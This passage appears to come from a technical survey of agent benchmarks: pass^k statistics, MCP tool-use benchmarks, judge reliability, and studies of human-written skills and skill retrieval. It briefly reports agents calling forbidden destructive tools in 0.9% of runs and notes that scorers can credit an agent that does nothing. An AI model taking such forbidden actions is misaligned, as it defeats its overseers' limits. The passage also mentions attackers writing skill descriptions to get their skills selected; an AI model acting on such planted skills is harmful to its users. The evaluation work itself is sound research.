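In the second row, pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.6³, or 0.216. In the third row, the agent is completely consistent. It solves each task either every time or never, so further attempts don't change its score. For a given single-attempt score, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. Raising a benchmark's average score to the power k therefore usually makes an agent look less consistent than it is.

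If GPT-5 had the same 52.56% chance of solving every MCPMark task, it would solve about 7.6% of them in all four runs (pass^4 = 0.5256⁴). Wu and colleagues measured 33.86%, so GPT-5 must solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The power formula is also inaccurate for a single task if p is estimated from only a few attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Of the 56 ways to choose three of those attempts, 20 contain only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 35.7%. Cubing 6/8 instead gives 42.2%. This method is too high on average because overestimating p raises the cube more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

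### DynamicMCPBench

DynamicMCPBench generates tasks from any set of MCP servers. Kamiński and colleagues ran it on 121 servers when they tested 24 models in July 2026, and they required success on all three attempts at a task. To create a task, one model pursues a goal on the live servers. If it succeeds, another model turns the recording of its run into a list of effects that a correct solution must produce. For a request to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google, for example, the agent has to obtain quarterly earnings and a year of prices for all three companies. The recorded run fetched the prices with a tool called `download`, but an agent that uses `get_price_history` gets the same credit. The scoring software checks the agent's tool calls and results for these effects without using a judge model, and it does not grade the final answer against a reference.

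The test had 750 tasks in 15 categories. Qwen3.7-Max did best with a pass^3 of 51.2%, followed by GLM-5.1 with 50.3% and Qwen3.6-35B, a model that runs on a single graphics processor, with 48.5%. The lowest score was 7.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that even the strongest agents solve only about half of the tasks, but their study included only smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%) and GPT-5.4 mini (25.7%), and none of those companies' flagship models.

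Qwen3.7-Max solved 58.9% of tasks on a single attempt and 51.2% on all three attempts (pass^3). If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been 20.4%. After one success on a task, it had about an 87% chance of succeeding on the other two attempts (51.2/58.9). More of its failures therefore came from tasks it never solved than from tasks it solved only sometimes. It might be less consistent in live use, because Kamiński and colleagues replayed recorded tool results, which kept the environment the same for every attempt.

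Long tasks were much harder than short ones. Averaged over all models, pass^3 was 39% when a task needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. The unmet requirements fall into these types:

- **Incomplete collection of results (49%).** The agent never obtained a value or piece of evidence that the task required.
- **Required tool never reached (32%).**
- **Wrong arguments (18%).**
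- **Right tool on the wrong server (1.5%).**

The agents also rarely used a forbidden destructive tool when one was available, doing so 75 times in 8,496 runs (0.9%).

The low rate of confusion between servers seems to conflict with Anthropic's observation that agents often pick the wrong tool when names are similar. The number of tools may explain the difference. Agents in the main test saw only the tools they needed plus eight distractors, and confusion stayed at about 1% even when every distractor shared a name with a correct tool. Kamiński and colleagues then gave one model, MiniMax-M3, all 1,168 tools at once for 150 of the tasks. Its single-attempt score fell from 44% to 36%, although each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

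Hiding most of the tools lowered scores more. When software selected the eight tools whose descriptions were closest to the request, MiniMax-M3 scored 24%. For about half of the tasks, the selection lacked at least one tool the agent needed. Across all the models and settings in this experiment, only one of 1,905 attempts with a needed tool missing succeeded. This result is compatible with the gains that Anthropic measured with tool search, because Anthropic's agent writes its own searches during the task and can try again, whereas the software here searched once, before the agent started. A tool-use score is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark's developers state which tools the agent could see.

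### MCP-Atlas from 62% to 88%

Bandi and colleagues reported a best score of 62.3%, by Claude Opus 4.5, in the first version of their paper in February 2026. In October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. These three scores each have a margin of error of about two points, so their order is uncertain.

Part of that 26-point rise came from a change in the test. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, let the harness retry calls after temporary tool errors, replaced the limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls per task, and rescored the models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8%, so the change in the test accounts for about 7.5 points of the rise and newer models for the remaining 18. Other models gained more. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 54.1% to 70.3%, moving from eight points behind Opus 4.5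 to half a point ahead.

A limit on turns can make a model score below its ability. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a security benchmark with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The post's results table doesn't include MCP-Atlas, so OpenAI's newest model has no published score on that benchmark to compare with those of Meta's and Anthropic's models.

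Developers' self-reported scores are harder to compare with Scale AI's. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page, which collects such scores, lists Moonshot's own score of 84.2% for its model Kimi K3. Moonshot used only the 500 public tasks, with a limit of 100 turns and a newer Gemini model as judge. Scale AI's score for the model on all 1,000 tasks is 82.3%. For Muse Spark 1.1, the page cites Meta's July 2026 evaluation report for the 88.1% and notes that Meta took the figure from Scale AI. The highest score on the page, 89.2%, comes from a Meta model card, with no record of who ran the test or which harness they used. It isn't on Scale AI's leaderboard, so 88.1% is the better figure to cite.

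Another reason to prefer independent tests is that a developer may not test the same model that it releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 for some published benchmark scores, while the version that most users received did worse.

Scores depend on which subset of tasks is used. Scale AI published half of the tasks and kept the other half private so that developers could not tune their models to them. Its leaderboard lists scores on the public half and on the full set for 20 models. Nineteen of them score higher on the public half, and the average difference across all 20 is 2.8 points. Because the full set includes the public half, the gap between the public and private halves is twice that. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 75.4% on the public tasks and 70.6% overall, which implies 65.8% on the private ones.

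The public half of the benchmark is probably easier than the other half. o3-pro scores almost nine points higher on the public half, and training on those tasks is unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI released the model in June 2025, before Scale AI announced the benchmark. If so, a developer's score on the public tasks will tend to be a few points above what the same model would get on Scale AI's leaderboard, even if the testing is otherwise identical.

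A good score on one benchmark may also not predict a good score on another. GPT-5.4 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, 56.7% to 40.2%, but Haiku leads on single attempts in DynamicMCPBench, 46.5% to 29.2%. Scale AI ran GPT-5.4 mini on MCP-Atlas at a very high reasoning setting, which could explain part of the reversal. The benchmarks also score different things. MCP-Atlas grades the facts in the final answer, while DynamicMCPBench grades what the agent did to obtain them.

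### Faulty tasks and strict scorers

Some failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Kamiński and colleagues compared each DynamicMCPBench task with the recorded run it came from. For 104 of the 750 tasks, the successful run did not produce everything the task required. Without those tasks, every model's score rises by about six points and the ranking stays the same.

They also had people review all the results of Qwen3.6-35B. The reviewers made 975 judgements, some results receiving more than one:

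| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer fails | 230 | 231 |

Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the scorer's passes but only half of its fails. They accepted 74% of the judged results, while the scorer accepted only 53%. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and call their scores lower bounds. It still weakens their headline result considerably, because a large part of this model's apparent failures may be good work that the scorer wrongly rejected. They have no such review for the other 23 models, so it is unclear whether a fairer scorer would also change the ranking. The abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scorer is reliable, but that figure measures how far the reviewers agreed with one another about the scorer. Their raw agreement with the scorer was 74%.

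In the review, people also found the stored reference answer fully correct for only 79% of the tasks, so comparing agents' answers with it would have penalised correct agents in about one case in five. That is a strong objection to scoring agents against reference answers from a model. It applies less to MCP-Atlas, where people wrote the tasks and checked the answers in several rounds.

MCP-Atlas scores depend on a judge model. Bandi and colleagues had three people rate the claims in 100 tasks, and the judge, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority 78% of the time. They call this agreement substantial, but raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters marked a claim as fulfilled. If the raters did so for 78% of the claims, a judge that approved every claim would agree with them just as often. Grading each claim separately is still better than giving the whole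 answer one grade, because each judgement is narrower and easier to check. But a gap of one or two points between models is small compared with the errors such a judge could make.

A model can also score higher on tasks written by models from its own family. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on such tasks in DynamicMCPBench and 46.4% on the rest. On average, the models had no such advantage, and some did worse on their own family's tasks. Excluding those tasks from each model's score moves GLM-5.1 from second place to third and hardly changes the rest of the ranking.

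### Credit for doing nothing

State checks avoid judge models, but they can pass an agent that does nothing. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so if the scorer compares only databases, an agent that takes no action will pass, and so will one that crashes before reading the request. A benchmark with more of these tasks gives such agents a higher score.

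Requiring the verifier to return 0 on the starting state cannot work as a safeguard here, because the starting state is also the correct final state. The scorer needs further evidence, such as a call that looked up the booking and a message that declined the refund. Developers can also run an agent that does nothing and publish its score as a baseline. A score of 35% is weaker evidence of ability if the baseline is 20% than if it is zero.

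For tasks that require a change, it helps to test the verification script itself. Experts building MCPMark altered the final state by hand to see whether each script could tell success from failure. Wu and colleagues also rechecked every task that no model had solved, since an impossible task and a very hard one produce the same score.

### Data that changes under the benchmark

A benchmark on live servers can go wrong even if its developers make no mistakes. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs against the original servers and classified the 938 calls that completed. Only 33% returned the same result. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different, and just 0.4% failed because a tool's interface had changed or its data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not determine, so the true rate of breakage could be higher.

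The drift varied widely by subject. Calls to developer tools, whose content is versioned and rarely changes, returned the same result 90% of the time, compared with 25% for government statistics and 19% for scientific and health sources. If a benchmark stores a fixed answer to a question about current statistics, an agent that correctly reports an updated figure will fail.

MCP-Atlas uses questions whose answers stay the same over time, fixed data in databases and documents, and a fixed version of each server. Searches still go to outside services, whose results may change. DynamicMCPBench allows questions about live data but replays recorded results during scoring, so every model works with the same data. As a result, an agent can only use information from the recorded run. If it makes a reasonable call that the original agent never made, it gets an error, and an entirely new route to the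 goal counts as a failure. Kamiński and colleagues' software also has a live mode without this restriction, but they don't use it for the leaderboard because a model's score would then depend on the day of the test.

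## How much do human-written skills help, and when do they hurt?

Measuring how much skills help takes a paired evaluation, because the same model might have solved many of the tasks without them. The same agent attempts the same tasks with and without skills, and the difference between the two pass rates is the effect of the skills. SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, applies this method to curated skills, which people wrote or checked. In the version of the paper with 87 tasks, curated skills raise the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. A few tasks go from near-certain failure to frequent success, but others gain little, and pass rates on some fall slightly.

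### The same task with and without skills

A SkillsBench task consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with the task's data and software), a reference solution and a verifier. Runs with skills differ only in that the container also holds a folder of skills in the `SKILL.md` format. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to decide from their descriptions whether to open them. After the run, the verifier script checks the output, for example whether a calculated distance falls within a set tolerance. The run passes only if every check succeeds.

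The 87 tasks span 8 domains. The contributors estimated that a human specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of them and more than four hours for 28. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task in both conditions, for a total of 9,396 runs. The table gives the average and six of the combinations. OpenHands is an open-source harness.

| Model and harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (pp) | Normalized gain (%) |
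|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.3, OpenHands | 22.8 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

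All 18 combinations did better with skills. GLM 5.1 gained the most and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the least. However, all 18 used the same tasks and skills, so this is weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be. The test also predates models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The last column uses a measure from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses. Normalized gain divides the improvement by the room there was for improvement:

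g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the normalized gain is (67.3 − 51.5) / (100 − 51.5) = 15.8 / 48.5 = 32.6%, so skills closed about a third of the gap between this agent and a perfect score. Grok 4.3 gained more points, 18.8, but it started 77.2 points short of a perfect score, so its normalized gain is 24.4%. The measure exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale. An agent that goes from 98% to 99% has a normalized gain of 50%, so Li and colleagues interpret the measure alongside the plain difference.

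Across all 18 combinations, the agents opened at least one of a task's skills in about 73% of the runs that offered them. The 16.6 points are therefore the effect of making skills available, whether or not the agents read them. Reading a skill may help more, but these runs can't show how much because the agents chose when to read one.

Skills can lower or raise the number of tokens an agent uses. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands used 1.09 million tokens per run instead of 1.77 million, and the price fell from $10.99 to $6.37. Gemini 3.1 Pro's use in the same harness rose from 1.82 million tokens to 4.02 million. A skill can save an agent from searching for a method, but it can also give the agent more steps to carry out.

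### Which tasks gain the most

The gains also differ by domain:

| Domain | Gain (pp) | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 9 |
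| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least in areas such as programming, where models have already learned a great deal. In one task, agents had to use US Geological Survey river-flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill named the agency's standard distribution, Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for fitting it. With the skill available, 68.5% of runs passed. In another task, on hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator, the pass rate rose from zero to 68.5% with a skill that explained where to find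 the filings and how to compare one quarter with the next.

The ten tasks with the largest gains contribute nearly half of the benchmark's total gain. They improved by 67.0 points on average, while the other 77 tasks improved by about 10 points. In software engineering, a single task nearly doubles the domain's average gain, from 6.2 points to 11.6. The pass rate on that task, which is about replaying a language model's cache, rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

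The way the benchmark's developers chose tasks also raises the average. They asked contributors for tasks that are "significantly easier with Skills". Reviewers ran agents with and without skills and rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. They kept 87 of 400 submissions. The developers also took skills from the top quarter of their quality scale, with a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. Their average is good evidence of what well-made skills can do on tasks that call for them, but it probably overstates what a typical public skill adds to a typical job.

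### More skills and longer skills

Tasks with many skills or very long ones gained less:

| Group of tasks | Tasks | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 34.4 | 53.4 | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 34.8 | 44.9 | 10.1 |
| Shortest instructions | 22 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 19.0 |
| Medium-length instructions | 22 | 19.8 | 41.2 | 21.5 |
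| Long instructions | 38 | 39.3 | 53.8 | 14.5 |
| Longest instructions | 5 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. The advice is sensible, but these figures don't establish it, because each row covers different tasks. Skill authors may write more documentation for complicated tasks, where any skill might help less. The most striking result, that the longest instructions gave almost no gain, comes from five tasks. A proper test would run the same task with the original skills and with shortened versions.

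The technical settings could also favour short skills. The paper lists an 8,000-token limit on conversation history, beyond which the oldest turns drop out. If every harness applied this limit, a long skill would take up much of the history and soon disappear from it.

### Tasks on which skills hurt

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. Scores fell most, by 7.4 points each, on scheduling exams and on detecting data theft with the network monitor Suricata. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points amounts to four runs, and the smallest drops amount to one. Some differences of this size would occur by chance even if the skills had no effect.

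The records of what the agents did are better evidence of harm than the pass rates. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on these tasks and found three causes of harm. Some skills led the agent to use a heavier method than the task needed. On a task about adaptive cruise control, the skill steered the agent towards an elaborate optimisation and away from a simpler route to a valid answer. Other skills replaced the model's own good approach with a generic recipe, as when translating Python code into Scala. In the Suricata task and a few others, the skill committed the agent to a framework or format that it could not debug.

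According to Li and colleagues, these skills all present one procedure as correct without limits on its use or a simpler fallback. In the four-part definition of a skill, their applicability condition C is too broad. Suppose the invoice skill required the agent to build a statistical matching model before comparing anything. That might suit an office with thousands of invoices, but an agent with five would do better to compare them directly, and the skill would include no guidance to do so. Li and colleagues propose that the header of `SKILL.md` state a skill's expected cost, the limits of its use and a lighter alternative.

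### Do the skills give away the answers?

A skill that contains the answer to a test question would raise an agent's score without showing that skills are useful. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that SkillsBench comes close to providing such skills. In their example, an agent must identify the days on which rivers flooded at certain USGS stations, and they write that the task's three skills together almost spell out the solution. One skill explains how to download water levels from the USGS interface, another gives the exact web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days.

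As a precaution, Li and colleagues forbade skills that contain a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it. Skill authors had to write each skill for a class of problems and independently of the benchmark. An automated check using a language model looked for violations, and maintainers reviewed every task that passed.

These checks can keep answers out of skills, but they still allow a skill that fits one task very closely. All three flood skills could help with any question about flood days at USGS stations, so they may satisfy the rule about classes of problems, but an agent that has all three has little left to plan. The objection is stronger because Li and colleagues, drawing on their ten most successful tasks, recommend that a skill include the exact file format that the verifier inspects and the property of the result that it tests. A user may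 well want to write down such requirements in real work, but in a benchmark they hint at how the result will be graded.

Liu and colleagues agree that curated skills raise scores. They ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times in each condition. With curated skills, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 35.4% to 51.2%, Kimi K2.5 from 21.8% to 38.9%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 20.5% to 31.6%. These gains of 11 to 17 points are similar to those Li and colleagues found. But when the agents had to search a collection of 34,000 public skills that did not include the curated ones, the gain almost disappeared. Much of the benefit seems to depend on a close match between skill and task. Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to SWE-Skills-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Tingxu Han and colleagues for skills in real-world software engineering, because it also gives the agent curated skills directly.

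*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident response, provides some evidence that skills can help without such a close match. It tests how well agents investigate a computer after a break-in. In each of ten scenarios, the agent receives a copy of the hacked machine's disk and the alerts from its security software, then writes reports and a repair plan. Three judge models score the results on 280 checkpoints. Detection scores depend on what the agent found, and planning scores on whether its plan would fix the problem completely.

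The researchers also gave some of the agents skills that describe how an experienced response team works. The skills contain general routines and report templates, but not the malicious files, expected findings or known vulnerabilities of the ten scenarios. Even so, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83% in one scenario, and Claude Opus 4.7's detection of mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart rose from 68% to 88%. Part of the improvement may come from the templates, since an agent that knows what a complete plan contains is more likely to write one. Wang and colleagues report individual gains but no average, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with SkillsBench.

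The same skills made GLM-5.1 worse at detection in two scenarios where it had done well without them. Its scores fell by 12 and 11 points, from 82.5% and 91.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attackers had left traces outside the categories the skill lists, and that the agent stopped looking once it had worked through the list. If so, the fault lies in the skill's termination condition, T. A checklist that makes a hurried agent more thorough can also lead an already thorough agent to stop early.

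SkillsBench also does not show which part of a skill produces the gain. Skills add text to the context window, which alone could change an agent's behavior, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered scores, which suggests that extra text is not enough, although the lower scores had several causes. Irrelevant text also seems unlikely to raise the pass rate on the hedge fund task from zero to 68.5%. A comparison with plain reference material would be more informative. If the agent did equally well when given only the name of the correct flood distribution, the useful part of that skill would be a fact rather than a procedure.

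### A study that found no significant gain

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from an earlier experiment with a hacking agent. The agent attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tools stayed the same, and only the documentation in the context window varied between the four conditions. The agent attempted each challenge three times in each condition, for a total of 180 runs.

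| Documentation | Tokens | Successful runs | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8 |
| With lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2 |
| With a solving procedure and attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4 |
| With all of these and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7 |

The pass rate rises with each step, but the differences could easily be due to chance. A test across all four conditions gives p = 0.71, and a test for a steady upward trend gives p = 0.25. The pass rate is 8.9 points higher in the last condition than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. The harness also loaded the documents in full at the start of a run, whereas an agent normally opens a skill when it needs one, so the documents were not, strictly speaking, skills.

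To explain the small difference, Chacko and colleagues propose the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis: the better the feedback from an agent's environment, the less a written skill adds. By good feedback they mean tool results that come quickly, have a fixed structure and are always the same for the same action. The hacking agent got such results from its tools, which were connected through MCP, and could tell within seconds whether an attack had worked. It could use the next tool result to correct a wrong step, so it had less need of written instructions.

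The idea is plausible for mistakes that a tool can report, such as a date in the wrong format. But the agent in the invoice example can't learn from an error message that the office accepts foreign payments that arrive slightly short. Chacko and colleagues also make this distinction, and predict that even within the same set of tasks, skills will still help where they supply conventions that the environment cannot.

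The experiment by Chacko and colleagues is too small to show that skills add little in this setting. If the true effect were the 8.9 points they observed, 45 runs per condition would give only about a one-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 290 runs per condition. Even if the effect were 16.6 points, the SkillsBench average, the study would miss it more than a third of the time. These estimates treat all runs as independent, but three attempts at the same challenge are not. Because every condition used the same 15 challenges, a paired analysis might have detected smaller effects, but the reported tests compare the conditions as separate groups. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that low statistical power may explain the result as much as a small effect does, and they claim only that their study cannot distinguish the effect from noise.

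Another problem is that the agent already succeeded in 35 of 45 runs without documentation, so it could improve on only ten. With the full documentation, it succeeded in four of those ten, a normalized gain of 40%, which is higher than that of any combination in SkillsBench. This figure is very unreliable with so few runs, but it shows how little the data support the claim that the benefit "collapses". Chacko and colleagues say that they cannot rule out such a ceiling effect and that testing their hypothesis requires harder tasks. Kassis and colleagues had the same problem with a file meant to convey an expert's judgement. Agents scored near the maximum with or without it, so the comparison could not show whether the file helped.

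In the current SkillsBench figures, skills raise the cybersecurity pass rate by 18.9 points, more than the average, but two of the seven tasks account for all of that gain. The pass rate rose by 81.5 points on a task about detecting intrusions and by 59.3 points on an audit of software dependencies. On the other five tasks, it fell by nearly 2 points on average. Those five include repairing known vulnerabilities and setting up programs that search for bugs, where an agent can run its work and see whether it functions, whereas overlooking an intrusion produces no error message. This split roughly fits the hypothesis, although the above-average overall gain seems to contradict it. But nobody predicted the split beforehand, and Li and colleagues advise against drawing general conclusions from so few tasks. Most of the seven also involve defending systems rather than breaking into them.

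Other comparisons between domains are inconclusive. Chacko and colleagues support their hypothesis with gains of 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, two domains they regard as having poor feedback. Both figures come from an earlier version of SkillsBench. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a survey by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), also describes an earlier version, with 86 tasks, 11 domains and 7 combinations of model and harness. The average gain has hardly changed since then, but the current version has no healthcare category and includes manufacturing tasks under industrial and physical systems, where the gain of 15.7 points is slightly below average.

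Software engineering, where compilers and tests provide a lot of feedback, gains less from skills than most domains. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but equally consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation, since models have also seen a lot of code in training. Yet the task with the largest gain, the cache replay, is also a software task. Even quick, orderly feedback doesn't help with a mistake it can't reveal. In the flood-risk task, code that fits the wrong distribution runs without an error and returns a believable number.

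An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the feedback. Chacko and colleagues propose giving some agents structured tool results and others raw command-line output, each with and without skills, on a larger set of security tasks. If their hypothesis is right, skills should help more when agents get raw output.

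## Can an agent find the right skill in a large library?

The agents in SkillsBench chose among a handful of skills that people had already matched to the task. A public registry, a site from which users or agents install skills, offers far more. Li and colleagues, who built SkillsBench, counted 2,014,000 public skills in spring 2026: 1,773,213 in marketplaces, 234,896 found directly on GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. Even if every GitHub and partner skill were also in a marketplace, about 1.77 million would remain. However, Li and colleagues could download the files of only 767,430 skills, partly because some authors had deleted their repositories or made them private.

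Other counts are lower. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, put the number of skills at more than 280,000 in late February. SkillsMP, the largest of five platforms in Zhou and colleagues' survey from May, had more than 700,000.

Progressive disclosure does not work at this scale. The median name and description in Kassis and colleagues' library takes up 67 tokens, so about 3,000 skills fill a 200,000-token window. Agents also become less accurate at choosing skills well before the window is full. *The Router Within* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that accuracy falls with the logarithm of the number of skills, so each tenfold increase lowers accuracy by about the same number of points.

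An agent with access to a large library can therefore fail at retrieval, selection or adaptation. Suppose the office manager's agent has no invoice skill and looks for one in a registry. Retrieval fails if the search doesn't return a suitable skill. Selection fails if the search returns five skills and the agent opens the wrong one or none at all. Adaptation fails if the best available skill was written for American bank exports and the agent follows it too literally, reading 3 February as 2 March.

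### Searching by description and by full text

Liu and colleagues tested all three steps in April 2026. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates and badly formed files. They then added the curated SkillsBench skills and compared five ways of searching for them. Recall@k is the share of a task's curated skills that appear among the top k results, averaged over tasks.

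| Search method | Recall@3 (%) | Recall@5 (%) | Recall@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search by meaning, with the task text as the query | 38.1 | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Agent searches by keyword | 24.1 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| Agent searches by meaning | 56.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Agent combines both, using names and descriptions | 57.7 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Agent combines both, using the full text as well | 57.3 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

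Searching by meaning relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "unpaid bills" can then find a skill about invoices, which a keyword search would miss. As with tools, an agent that writes its own queries and revises them does much better than software that searches once, but even the best method misses about a third of the curated skills. Recall may understate how useful the results are, because returning a different skill that would work as well counts as a miss.

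Adding the full text hardly helped in this test, but *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it helped a lot. The study searched about 80,000 skills for the ones that 75 SkillsBench tasks need. Three existing search systems ranked a needed skill first for 56% to 68% of tasks when given the skills' instructions, but for only 19% to 25% when given just names and descriptions, a drop of 37 to 44 points. Descriptions have a median length of 21 words, compared with 704 for the instructions. Many skills also have similar descriptions. For example, `audio-transcriber` looks right for a task that needs local transcription with timestamps, but it sends the files to a cloud service.

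The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' agent could read the instructions in every condition. Each search result included the first 100 words of the skill file, and the agent could request the rest. The systems that Zheng and colleagues tested could not check the instructions after a search.

Better descriptions would close part of the gap. When Zheng and colleagues had a model rewrite the correct skills' descriptions using each skill's full text, the systems they tested this way ranked a needed skill first for 53% to 61% of tasks. This helps honest authors, but an attacker can also write a description to get their own skill selected.

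Zheng and colleagues' system, SkillRouter, uses the full text of each skill and works in two stages. A small model computes an embedding for every skill in advance and picks the 20 closest to each request. A second small model then reads the request alongside each of the 20 and ranks them. SkillRouter puts a needed skill first for 74.0% of tasks, compared with 68.0% for a system about 13 times its size, and typically takes half a second. The six-point gap amounts to four or five tasks out of 75, and on a second test with 256 queries the two systems scored almost the same (64.1% and 63.7%). SkillRouter's advantage in speed is therefore clearer than its advantage in accuracy.

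Finding one needed skill is also easier than finding all of them. Of the 75 tasks, 51 need more than one skill, and SkillRouter's top ten contained all the needed skills for only 35% of those 51.

### From forced loading to no skills

Liu and colleagues' comparison of curated skills with no skills was part of an experiment with six conditions, which shows how much imperfect search lowers performance. In the first, and easiest, the agent had to load all the curated skills. In the second it could choose whether to load them, as in SkillsBench itself. The third added related but unsuitable skills to bring the total to five. In the fourth, the agent searched a collection that included the curated skills and received five skills. The fifth was the same, except that the curated skills were removed from the collection. In the sixth the agent had no skills. The table gives the pass rates of two models.

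| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, forced loading | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, free choice | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Curated skills with distractors | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Search, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Forced loading of curated skills raises Claude's score by 20 points. Letting Claude choose which skills to load and adding a few distractors reduces that gain by 11.9 points, even before Claude has to search. This is partly because Claude often doesn't open all the curated skills. It did so in 49% of runs when it had only those skills, and in 31% when there were distractors. Having to search reduces the gain by another 3.4 points, and removing the curated skills reduces it by 1.7 more, which leaves a gain of 3.0.

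Other models lose performance at different stages. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with free choice (38.9%) as with forced loading (38.5%), and 33.5% when it had to search. Its largest drop, to 19.8%, came when the curated skills were removed, so its main difficulty was the lack of a skill that fitted the task.

Without curated skills, Kimi and Qwen fell below their baselines of 21.8% and 20.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more easily misled by irrelevant skills. The loading rates fit this explanation, since Claude opened a skill in only 16% of these runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. But with 252 runs per condition, Kimi fell short by five runs and Qwen by two, which could easily be chance. Claude's remaining gain of seven or eight runs is hardly more certain.

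These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who conclude from SkillsBench that discovery is usually not the bottleneck. But SkillsBench leaves little to discover, because 66 of its 87 tasks come with three skills or fewer, all of them relevant. In that setting, Liu and colleagues' figures for Claude largely agree with Li and colleagues' conclusion. Forcing Claude to load every curated skill raised its pass rate by only 4.2 points, and it still failed 44.6% of the time, so most of its failures had some other cause. Qwen is an exception, since forced loading raised its pass rate by 9.6 points. The two papers also count differently. Li and colleagues count discovery as successful if the agent opens any of the task's skills, although a task may need several.

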